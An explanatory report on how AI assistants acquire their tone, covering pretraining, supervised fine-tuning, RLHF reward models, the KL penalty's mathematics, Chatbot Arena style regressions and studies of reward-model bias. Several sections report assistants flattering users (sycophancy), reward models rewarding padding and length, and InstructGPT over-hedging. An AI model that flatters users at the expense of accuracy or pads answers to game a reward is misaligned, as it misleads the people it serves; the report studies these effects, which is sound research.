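# Where AI assistants get their tone: reward design and the rest of training

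## What is preference tuning, and how much of a model's style can it decide?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Most of these assistants have a recognisable style that is friendly, orderly, eager to help and often rather formal. Developers shape that style partly through preference tuning, which trains a model towards answers that somebody judged better than others. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a score, and the developer trains the assistant to score well. People who compare answers react to how an answer sounds as well as to what it says, so the score is an obvious possible source of this style. There are other possible sources, some of which affect the model earlier in training.

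A model asked why someone's bread did not rise might write, "The most probable cause is inactive yeast. It is advisable to test the yeast in warm water before use." It might instead write, "Oh no, how frustrating after all that waiting! I'd bet on the yeast. Next time, stir a little into warm water first and see if it foams." A third possible answer is "Dead yeast, probably. Test it in warm water." All three give the same diagnosis and advice, but they differ in tone, the attitude an answer conveys to its reader, and in register, the variety of language suited to a situation. A model that can write all three assigns each some probability. An assistant voice, the recurring mix of tone, register, wording and layout that users come to recognise, appears when one kind of answer gets most of the probability across many questions.

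### Where tone can enter

The first influence on a model's style is the text it learns from in pretraining, when a developer trains it to predict an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book (2026), a textbook on training assistants, compares a base model with an assistant trained from it. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, some dated notices and the remark that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, answered in two tidy sentences.

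The base model could easily produce both of those sentences. Web text includes formal reports, kind advice and rude forum replies, and a base model can continue any of them. The forum post *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* describes a model trained on the writing of three people, rude Larry, polite Bob and helpful Alice. Later training makes answers like Larry's rarer without erasing them. The post offers this as an intuition and predicts that it will fail under strong reinforcement learning. It fits the mathematics of milder training quite well.

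Post-training is everything that turns a base model into an assistant. Its historical template is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from the base model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in three steps. In the first, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and doesn't yet involve a reward. The model picks up the register of whoever wrote the examples, so it becomes stiff if their answers are stiff.

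In the second step, contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. These rankings reflect the taste of the raters and of whoever instructs them. The written standard by which Ouyang and colleagues judged their models included a customer-service manner. In the instructions for the final evaluations, they told contractors to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and the rating form had a box for answers "inappropriate for customer assistant".

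Other developers collect preferences differently. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes sliding scales from "A is much better" to "B is much better", as well as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chat products. Some early projects recorded preferences on an eight-point scale and then kept only the winner for training. A comparison decided by a mild liking for a friendlier phrase then counts as much as one decided by a strong objection to a factual mistake. Lambert also notes that developers prefer to have raters compare answers from the model they are training, or from a closely related one. If all of those answers are formal, raters cannot choose a casual one.

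To finish the second step, OpenAI's researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the third step, they trained the SFT model further with reinforcement learning. The model wrote answers to prompts from a pool of about 31,000, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a version trained with SFT alone about 73% of the time. That figure covers everything they liked about the answers, so it doesn't measure how much tone contributed.

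A popular alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In *Beyond "Just Style"*, an appendix to the textbook, Lambert compares Tülu 3 70B's answers to a question about RLHF before and after its DPO stage. The first answer was four paragraphs of plain prose. The second gave much the same information with a numbered list, bold labels and separate headings for applications and challenges, although the developers had used a variant of DPO designed to control length. This is only one prompt, but it illustrates how preference tuning can change a model's style.

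Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct, supplies the score. The last influence, the system prompt, comes after training. It is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and it steers a model without altering it. Ouyang and colleagues tested something similar by asking models to continue sentences likely to provoke toxic text. With an added instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without the instruction, the two did about equally well, and when asked for offensive text, InstructGPT wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3. On this measure, post-training left the model's default manner roughly unchanged but made it far more responsive to requests for a particular manner.

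### From comparisons to a score

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each answer gets a score r, and the scores determine how often one answer beats another:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between the scores counts, since adding the same number to both changes nothing. Turned round, the formula says that the gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks A:

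r(A) − r(B) = ln( P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) )

To train the reward model, a developer adjusts it to make the observed winners of the pairs as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −ln P(winner beats loser). If raters see many pairs of answers with the same content, one formal and one casual, and choose the casual one 55% of the time, the best-fitting scores lie about 0.2 apart, because ln(0.55/0.45) is about 0.2. An answer that 95% of raters prefer, say because the other one is plainly wrong, leads by about 2.9. The gap for tone is much smaller, but whether it is negligible depends on the next step.

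### Reward against inheritance

If a developer trained a model only to maximise reward, the model would end up giving the single highest-scoring answer to every prompt. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which preference tuning starts, usually the one that SFT produced. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

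KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved from the reference model. For each answer the new model writes, we divide the answer's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference model. KL is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model's answers become less varied.

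This problem has an exact solution. For any prompt, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(reward / β)

At its optimum, preference tuning reweights the starting model's probabilities. For two kinds of answer, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by exp(gap / β).

Suppose a reference model answers the bread question formally 80% of the time and casually 20% of the time, and the reward favours the casual answer by 0.2. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(2), about 7.4. This raises the casual answer's weight from 0.2 to 1.48, while the formal answer's stays at 0.8. Dividing each weight by the total gives the casual answer a probability of about 65%, so the model now usually answers casually. With β = 0.5, the multiplier is only exp(0.4), about 1.5, and the formal answer keeps a probability of about 73%, even though the raters,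 reward model and starting point are the same. The two tones are equally likely at β ≈ 0.14.

If the reward does not depend on tone, the multiplier is exp(0), which is 1, and the model keeps the formal tone it had before RLHF at every value of β. Someone who saw only the finished assistant might well mistakenly attribute its formality to RLHF.

DPO aims at the same optimum by a different method. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution to show that an answer's reward equals β times the logarithm of its new probability over its reference probability, plus a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore adjust the model directly until its probability ratios predict the raters' choices. In the example, with β = 0.1, the casual answer's probability was multiplied by 3.24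 and the formal answer's by 0.44, and 0.1 × ln(3.24/0.44) gives the original reward gap of 0.2. The report's question about the reward therefore also applies to DPO, even though DPO trains no separate reward model.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Because the reward is divided by β, a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model's output. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had people compare pairs of short scientific abstracts. Participants chose the version with more of the words typical of AI prose 52.4% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.096. If a model starts out equally likely to write either version, the optimally tuned model writes the preferred one about 72% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.02. These settings are realistic. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02 for InstructGPT,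 and Rafailov and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one of their DPO experiments.

| Penalty strength β | Casual answers, from a start of 20% and a reward gap of 0.2 | Preferred version, from a start of 50% and a reward gap of 0.096 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.02 | over 99.9% | 99% |

When β = 1 and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, it reproduces the raters' split. In the bread example, β is also 1 and raters favour the casual answer by 55% to 45%, but the model gives it only 23% of the time because the formal starting point still dominates. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the penalty passes the reference model's bias to the final model, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly. They also describe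 the opposite extreme, which they call preference collapse. With no penalty at all, the model gives the preferred answer every time, even if only 51% of raters prefer it. They propose a different penalty that rewards variety, so that the best result is for the model to match the raters' proportions. In tests on two small models, it reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

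Developers often run several rounds of preference tuning, and some use the result of each round as the reference model for the next. This has an effect similar to weakening the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, k such rounds are equivalent to one round with β divided by k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore reduce the formal bread answer to 35%, compared with 73% after one round. In the paper's experiments, the equivalence held for the reward model's score, but resetting the reference model achieved a clearly higher true reward than using a small β.

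So far each tone has had one fixed score, but "casual" covers thousands of possible answers with different scores, and their average can mislead about whether training will make the tone more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the general rule. The paper is about sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, but its theorem holds for any measurable trait of an answer. At the optimum, a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(reward / β) among the reference model's answers. (The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here.) If the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of answers with and without the trait is enough to predict the direction of the change, but if it is weak, the few highest-scoring answers can determine it.

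For example, suppose every formal answer scores 0, while nine in ten casual answers score −0.1 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 0.5. The average casual answer is then slightly worse than a formal one, so a developer who checked only the average scores would predict a more formal model. At β = 1, the casual share does fall, from 20% to just under that. At β = 0.1, it rises to 79%, and nearly all of those casual answers are the charming kind.

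The same theorem applies to rewards that seem unrelated to tone. An arithmetic check gives a correct solution full marks whether it is chatty or stiff. But if the reference model is right more often when it writes in careful, textbook-like steps, RLVR will make that style more common, even though no one asked for it. For RLVR to leave tone unchanged, the score must not depend on tone, and tone must also be unrelated to what the scoring rule rewards.

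A developer can amplify a style even without further training. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the product shows only the one with the highest reward. In the fixed-score version of the bread example, a casual answer is shown whenever the model writes at least one. If 20% of the model's answers start out casual, that happens 59% of the time with four samples and 83% with eight. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter, because only the ranking determines which answer is shown. A 50.1% preference among raters would have the same effect as a 90% preference, provided the reward model had learned it.

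### Where practice departs from the formula

All these percentages assume a perfectly learned reward and a fully reached optimum. Neither is available.

Ouyang and colleagues report that their reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. This is respectable, since two contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but it is poor evidence that the reward models learned which tone raters prefer. Suppose raters prefer one tone by 52.4% to 47.6% and the reward model has learned the reverse. On pairs that differ only in tone, its accuracy would be less than five percentage points lower than if it had learned the correct preference. Most pairs also differ in many other ways, so its overall accuracy would hardly change. A model trained on that reward would still drift towards the tone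 that most raters liked less.

Shapira and colleagues point out that PPO approaches the optimum only if training runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Developers stop earlier, sometimes on purpose. Xiao and colleagues regard early stopping as a partial remedy for collapse, and in the bread example it would leave the formal voice with a larger share than the formula gives it. Rafailov and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of training method matters. When they trained models to write positive film reviews, DPO got more reward than PPO at the same distance from the reference model, although both methods pursue the same objective. OpenAI's researchers changed the objective itself for InstructGPT. They mixed in further training on ordinary pretraining text to undo some losses in ability, which adds a pull towards the habits of web prose that the formula does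 not include.

Tones that a model rarely uses are harder to reinforce. In theory, a small enough β can raise an answer's probability from one in a thousand to near certainty, though a probability of zero stays at zero. But in reinforcement learning, the model has to write an answer before it can be scored, so a tone that appears once in a thousand tries has very little chance of being rewarded. The example answers in SFT matter so much for style partly because they determine which tones are common enough for the reward to reinforce.

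The formula is therefore best taken as a guide to direction and rough size. The voice comes mostly from the starting model if the reward gap divided by β is small compared with the starting log odds (ln 4, or about 1.4, for the 80-to-20 model), and mostly from preference tuning if it is several times larger. With β values like those in the published recipes and reward gaps of the size raters produce, either outcome is possible.

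### What "caused by the reward" can mean

People who blame the reward for an assistant's manner may mean any of three things: the raters' judgements, what the reward model learned from them, or the developer's decisions about which signals to use and how heavily to weigh them. An example from InstructGPT involves all three. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model said the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved before saying that the pumpkin would probably be destroyed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect, though they did not test this, that the over-hedging began with their own instructions to reward epistemic humility. The raters then tended to favour answers that hedged, and the reward model learned the pattern. If so, it would be unfair to attribute the cautious tone to the raters' taste, because they were following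 instructions.

To find out what raters contribute to an assistant's tone, researchers could have two groups judge the same answers, or one group judge them under two sets of instructions, and then train two reward models and two assistants in exactly the same way. Any consistent difference in tone would come from the judgements. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how instructions and rating screens affect a model's behaviour. Outsiders can seldom run this experiment on a real assistant because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

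The reward model needs a different check, in which researchers leave the ratings unchanged, write pairs of answers that differ only in tone, and have both the raters and the reward model judge them. If the raters split 52.4% to 47.6%, a reward model that reflects their preference accurately should score the two tones about 0.1 apart. A gap of 0.5 would mean that most of the preference arose while the reward model was being trained, perhaps because the friendly answers in the training pairs also happened to be more accurate. Retraining the reward model from a different starting point would show whether the excess was a chance result of one run.

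The developer can change a model's style by changing the mix of reward models, even if the ratings and the reward models themselves stay the same. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) states that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that training produces, and the formula shows why. Suppose the gap of 0.2 in favour of casual answers comes from a reward model for helpfulness, and the developer halves its weight to make room for a correctness check that is neutral about tone. The gap falls to 0.1. At β = 0.1, the casual share then ends at about 40% instead of 65%, so the assistant stays mostly formal. The developer's choice of β also affects the style.

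One can also keep the whole reward fixed and change the reference model, for instance by writing the SFT examples in another register. If one model starts at 80% formal and another at 20%, and both get the same reward gap of 0.2 in favour of casual answers, they finish at 73% and 14% formal at β = 0.5, so nearly all of the original difference remains. At β = 0.02 both finish near zero, and the starting point no longer matters. Comparing one model before and after preference tuning measures how far the tone moved, but it cannot separate the effects of the instructions, the raters, the reward model and the weighting, because they all acted on the model at once.

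## Which ways of writing do raters and reward models favour?

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Its operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry formula. A model can win votes with better content or with a more appealing manner, and an ordinary rating mixes the two. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate them by adding terms for style:

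log odds that A beats B = rating of A's model − rating of B's model + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z measures how far the two answers differ in one feature, such as length or the number of headings. The regression estimates the ratings together with each γ, which measures how strongly that feature influences votes. For length, z is the difference in tokens (words or pieces of words) divided by the total for both answers. Twenty extra tokens therefore give a z of 0.33 if the shorter answer has 20 tokens, but only 0.02 if it has 500.

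Length had by far the largest effect. Markdown, the simple markup for headings, bold type and lists, mattered much less. After adjusting for style, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published by Chen, Chiang and colleagues in April 2025, added emojis and tone to the regression. A language model read each conversation and sorted the assistant's side into one of five tones, from "very negative" (angry or sarcastic, for example) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic). It was told to ignore how cheerful or gloomy the subject was. Chen and colleagues also ran a version without length and markdown.

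| Feature | Coefficient, all features included | Coefficient, only tone and emojis |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | |
| Headings | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold type | 0.0135 | |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

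The features are normalised, so the coefficients are better for comparing features than for predicting single votes. Friendly and enthusiastic tones gained votes, neutral and mildly negative tones lost them, and emojis made almost no difference. An enthusiastic tone had about the same effect as headings, and length had about eight times as much. When the regression controlled for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

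The raw effects look larger, with positive answers beating neutral ones 59% of the time and very positive answers beating them 64% of the time. If tone alone caused these differences, they would correspond to reward gaps of about 0.35 and 0.56, well above the 0.2 in the bread example. But voters don't seem to always want cheerfulness, since very negative answers also beat neutral ones, by 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to users who had asked the model to make fun of them.

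### Why votes cannot settle the cause

Nobody assigned tones to answers at random, so warm answers may win for reasons other than tone. When the regression includes only tone and emojis, very positive answers lead neutral ones by 0.088. Adding length and markdown cuts the lead to 0.054, so more than a third of the apparent advantage came from the length and layout of enthusiastic answers. Some of the rest may come from unmeasured differences between models, since those that write warmly may also be newer and more capable in ways that a single overall rating doesn't capture.

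A regression can also over-correct for style. If a long answer wins because it covers a case that the short one left out, the regression may attribute the win to length and lower the model's rating undeservedly. Li and colleagues give the example of a worked explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. They planned randomised trials for this reason. A model's fall in the adjusted ranking is therefore weak evidence that style had been hiding poor content.

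### Raters trust a confident answer

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came closer to an experiment by varying the manner of the answers. They instructed several models to respond either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of crowdworkers scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

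The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers, and missed fewer in cautious ones. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. The comparison excludes refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of answers when the models had to sound unsure.

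Assertiveness and overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may have raised the scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. In another test, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that belonged to a different question. Raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they also found more factual errors in it, even though changing the question had not made its statements less true. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression early and then judge the details by it. If they are right, a tone that makes a good first impression can also raise the marks for accuracy.

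Hosking and colleagues asked these crowdworkers to judge quality by whatever criteria they felt were important. The raters had no instructions to favour confidence, and no customer-service standard like the one for InstructGPT. They marked responses down most for refusals, and much less for factual errors.

A model that learns from such scores would probably become more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues rightly call this preliminary evidence, since the models also differed in many other ways.

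### How far reward models depart from people

A reward model may reproduce raters' preferences, exaggerate them or pick up others by accident. To find out which happens, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had people and reward models judge pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

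To make a pair, GPT-4o wrote an ordinary answer, rewrote it with more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites because rewriting changes a text in small unintended ways, and they wanted both answers to have been rewritten. Each feature had 100 pairs, and the majority of three people decided which answer in each pair was better. The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

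The reward models gave the structured answer a higher score in 89.5% of pairs. That sounds like a severe bias, but people chose the structured answer about equally often, and their majority disagreed with the reward models on only about one pair in eight. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked participants to pay close attention to content and formatting. People's preference was weaker in the Skywork training data, where they had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had a list. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when little else differs. (Their appendix prints the prompt for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be, presumably by mistake.)

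Other features produced much larger disagreements. The reward models scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, but people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Long answers do well on Chatbot Arena, but those answers usually contain more information, while the extra words in these pairs were padding. A reward model trained on ordinary answers can easily learn to reward length itself instead of the content that raters liked. The same may have happened with jargon. In the training data, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had it, perhaps because it was often the more expert answer.

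The findings on flattery are harder to interpret. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time and the reward models slightly less often, but the two disagreed on 40.6% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, to act as judges, and these picked the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with such judges could therefore make an assistant more flattering than people prefer.

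To repair the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward model to rank that answer lower. They used between 500 and 1,000 new examples per feature. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. It fell by only 3 points for length, which is within the margin of error, although the reward models did choose long answers less often. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points, also within the margin of error. This is unsurprising, because the reward models hadn't favoured these two features more than people did, and the training made them favour the features even less.

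### Corrections that overshoot

Several newer reward models are biased against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small language model. On school mathematics problems, it compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The older model scored padded answers too highly. Several of the newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, were more likely to rank a correct answer below a wrong one if the correct answer was long.

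All five reward models penalised doubt. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher, although the hedged one would mislead a reader less. This matches what Hosking and colleagues found in people, and it could well contribute to the self-assured tone of many assistants.

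Flattery also persisted. The researchers chose questions that a reward model got right and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the styles of particular language models. For answers to real users' prompts, they compared each answer's probability under one language model with its typical probability under nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen, for example, is written in a Qwen-like way. They then checked whether such answers got higher or lower rewards. The correlations were weak on average, at about 0.1 in either direction, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size with some language models. The researchers roughly estimate that this kind of style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average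 and 4–16% in the strongest cases. Even small effects can matter, because preference tuning divides them by β.

Their correction works on the reward model's internal activity, the list of numbers h that it computes for an answer before turning it into a score. The researchers average h over hedged answers and over direct answers, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then remove that component from every answer:

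corrected h = h − (p · h) p

This needs no retraining. It reduced the biases about length and doubt, and a preference for options in certain positions in a list. With all three corrections, average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. After the correction for doubt, the reward models favoured direct answers on questions they had got right and hedged answers on those they had got wrong, as they should.

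This method did not work for flattery. Making a reward model less likely to agree with users' wrong suggestions also made it less likely to agree with their correct ones, or had other drawbacks. Users are often right, so a single direction can't separate flattery from accuracy. Fein and colleagues say the preference for particular models' styles is also hard to correct this way, because style is linked to content.

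There is less evidence that a cheerful tone alone misleads reward models. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 1% of a large set of preference pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. An older reward model, also based on DeBERTa, agreed with the human choice on 74% of pairs before the rewriting and 71% after. The odds of a new mistake were 13% higher when the answer people had chosen became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected answer became more positive. The effect is small, and newer reward models may behave differently.

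### What a reward model inherits

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with some preferences. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this by giving ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000.

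One developer had trained two of these reward models on the same preferences, one from Gemma and one from Llama. The Gemma version scored "LOVE" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The Llama version scored "freedom" highest, and its lowest scores went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, which the researchers attribute to training data in which such words appear mainly in rejected answers. The scores thus reflect both the preference data and the base model.

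In most cases, common words also scored higher than rare ones. This was partly because common words tend to be more pleasant, but after the researchers controlled for sentiment, some of the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on how the question was worded. Christian and colleagues suspect that this unintended preference comes from the base model, which has learned to expect frequent words.

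Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced the inheritance more directly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. Reward models based on Gemma leaned towards words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those based on Llama leaned towards words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The pretrained Gemma and Llama models already showed the same difference in their word probabilities.

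The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the difference shrank until about a third of the way through training, then stopped shrinking. Training on about 100,000 or more largely removed it. In a similar test, however, a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 preferences. Another developer's pair of reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000, though that developer used a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

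One-word answers about values are only indirect evidence about tone. Christian, Thompson and colleagues write that RLHF deals effectively with style and tone, in contrast to values, but they didn't test this. A leaning towards words like "love" and "friends" might favour warmer answers, or it might affect only answers to questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?" The experiments do show that the same ratings can yield different rewards. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant through the reward as well as through the reference model.

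### If raters like what is familiar

Raters themselves may favour whatever a language model already tends to write. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. Psychologists have long known that people like things better after repeated exposure and that text which is easy to process seems more truthful. Zhang and colleagues use an answer's probability under a base model as a measure of how familiar it looks, and split the reward into two parts:

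reward = usefulness + α × ln(reference probability)

The number α says how much raters value familiarity for its own sake. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum of preference tuning makes an answer's new probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(usefulness / β) × exp((α / β) × ln(reference probability))

The last factor equals the reference probability raised to the power α/β. The new probability is therefore proportional to

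(reference probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If two answers are equally useful, their new odds are the old odds raised to the power γ. Suppose a model has only two answers to the bread question, a formal one with a probability of 80% and a casual one with 20%, or odds of 4 to 1. If α equals β, then γ is 2, so the odds become 16 to 1 and the formal answer's probability rises to 94%. If the model had started out 80% casual, it would have ended up 94% casual. The reward makes whichever tone was already more common dominant, even though it doesn't favour formal or casual writing in itself.

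To check whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that had been rated equally correct in HelpSteer, a public collection of human ratings. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model to measure familiarity and 0.65 using another. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful. Juzek and Ward found a much weaker preference, 52.4%, for AI-typical words. In four other collections, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54–62% of the time. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in one of the four, so not all of these results reflect human taste.

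Zhang and colleagues estimated the α of 0.57 from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, α must therefore be divided by 100, which gives a γ of about 1.06 when β = 0.1. Using 0.57 directly would wrongly give a γ of 6.7 and raise the formal answer from 80% to 99.99%.

Even so, the effect is substantial, because whole answers differ widely in probability. Two 100-token answers that are one standard deviation apart in the HelpSteer data differ in log-probability by about 0.6 per token, or 60 in total. With γ at 1.06, the odds of the more typical answer relative to the other rise by a factor of about 30. The effect on tone depends on whether formal answers are individually more typical than casual ones, not just more numerous.

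Zhang and colleagues also found that they could recover about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing by asking models for five answers, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer.

Typicality bias probably doesn't fully explain repetitive output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and dataset, output can be more varied than the data it should match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) describes models that should choose evenly among several options but pick the same one more than 94% of the time, and attributes this to instruction tuning. Some habits have specific origins. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern involving a lighthouse and the name Elias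 to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data.

Where typicality bias does operate, the reward makes the model's tone more uniform, but which tone becomes dominant depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If raters had no preference for familiar text, α would be zero and the formal answer would stay at 80%. That preference isn't fully independent of pretraining, since people and base models have both learned what is normal from ordinary writing.

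The calculation also assumes that preference tuning starts from the same model that defines "familiar". In practice, tuning usually starts from an SFT model, while Zhang and colleagues used base models to measure familiarity. The new probability is then proportional to the SFT model's probability, times the base model's probability to the power α/β, times exp(usefulness / β). If a developer had used SFT to teach a model an unusual tone, this reward would pull it back towards the kind of prose common in pretraining.

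## What happened when developers changed the reward?

The most direct way to find out how a reward affects an assistant's tone is to change only the reward and compare the results. Academic researchers have done this with small models since 2023, and Meta has done it with its public chatbot. OpenAI's two best-known accidents, a flattering version of ChatGPT and a surge in goblin metaphors, are harder to interpret because the company changed other things as well.

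### Rewarding length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train models with 7 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on three sets of preferences: people's judgments of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences for conversations. Answers became longer in all three cases. For general questions, the average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

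To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers sorted the answers by length into bands of 20 tokens and measured the gain within each band. Gains within bands made up 2% of the total for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions. The rest came from longer answers.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

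reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The target for general questions was 156 tokens, so an answer of exactly 156 tokens scored 1, and an answer of 78 or 234 tokens scored 0.5. For comparison, the researchers also had the SFT model write eight answers and picked the longest. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won against ordinary answers from the SFT model.

| Preferences | PPO with the reward model | PPO with length only | Longest of eight SFT answers |
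|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Technical questions | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Conversations | 63% | 64% | 52% |

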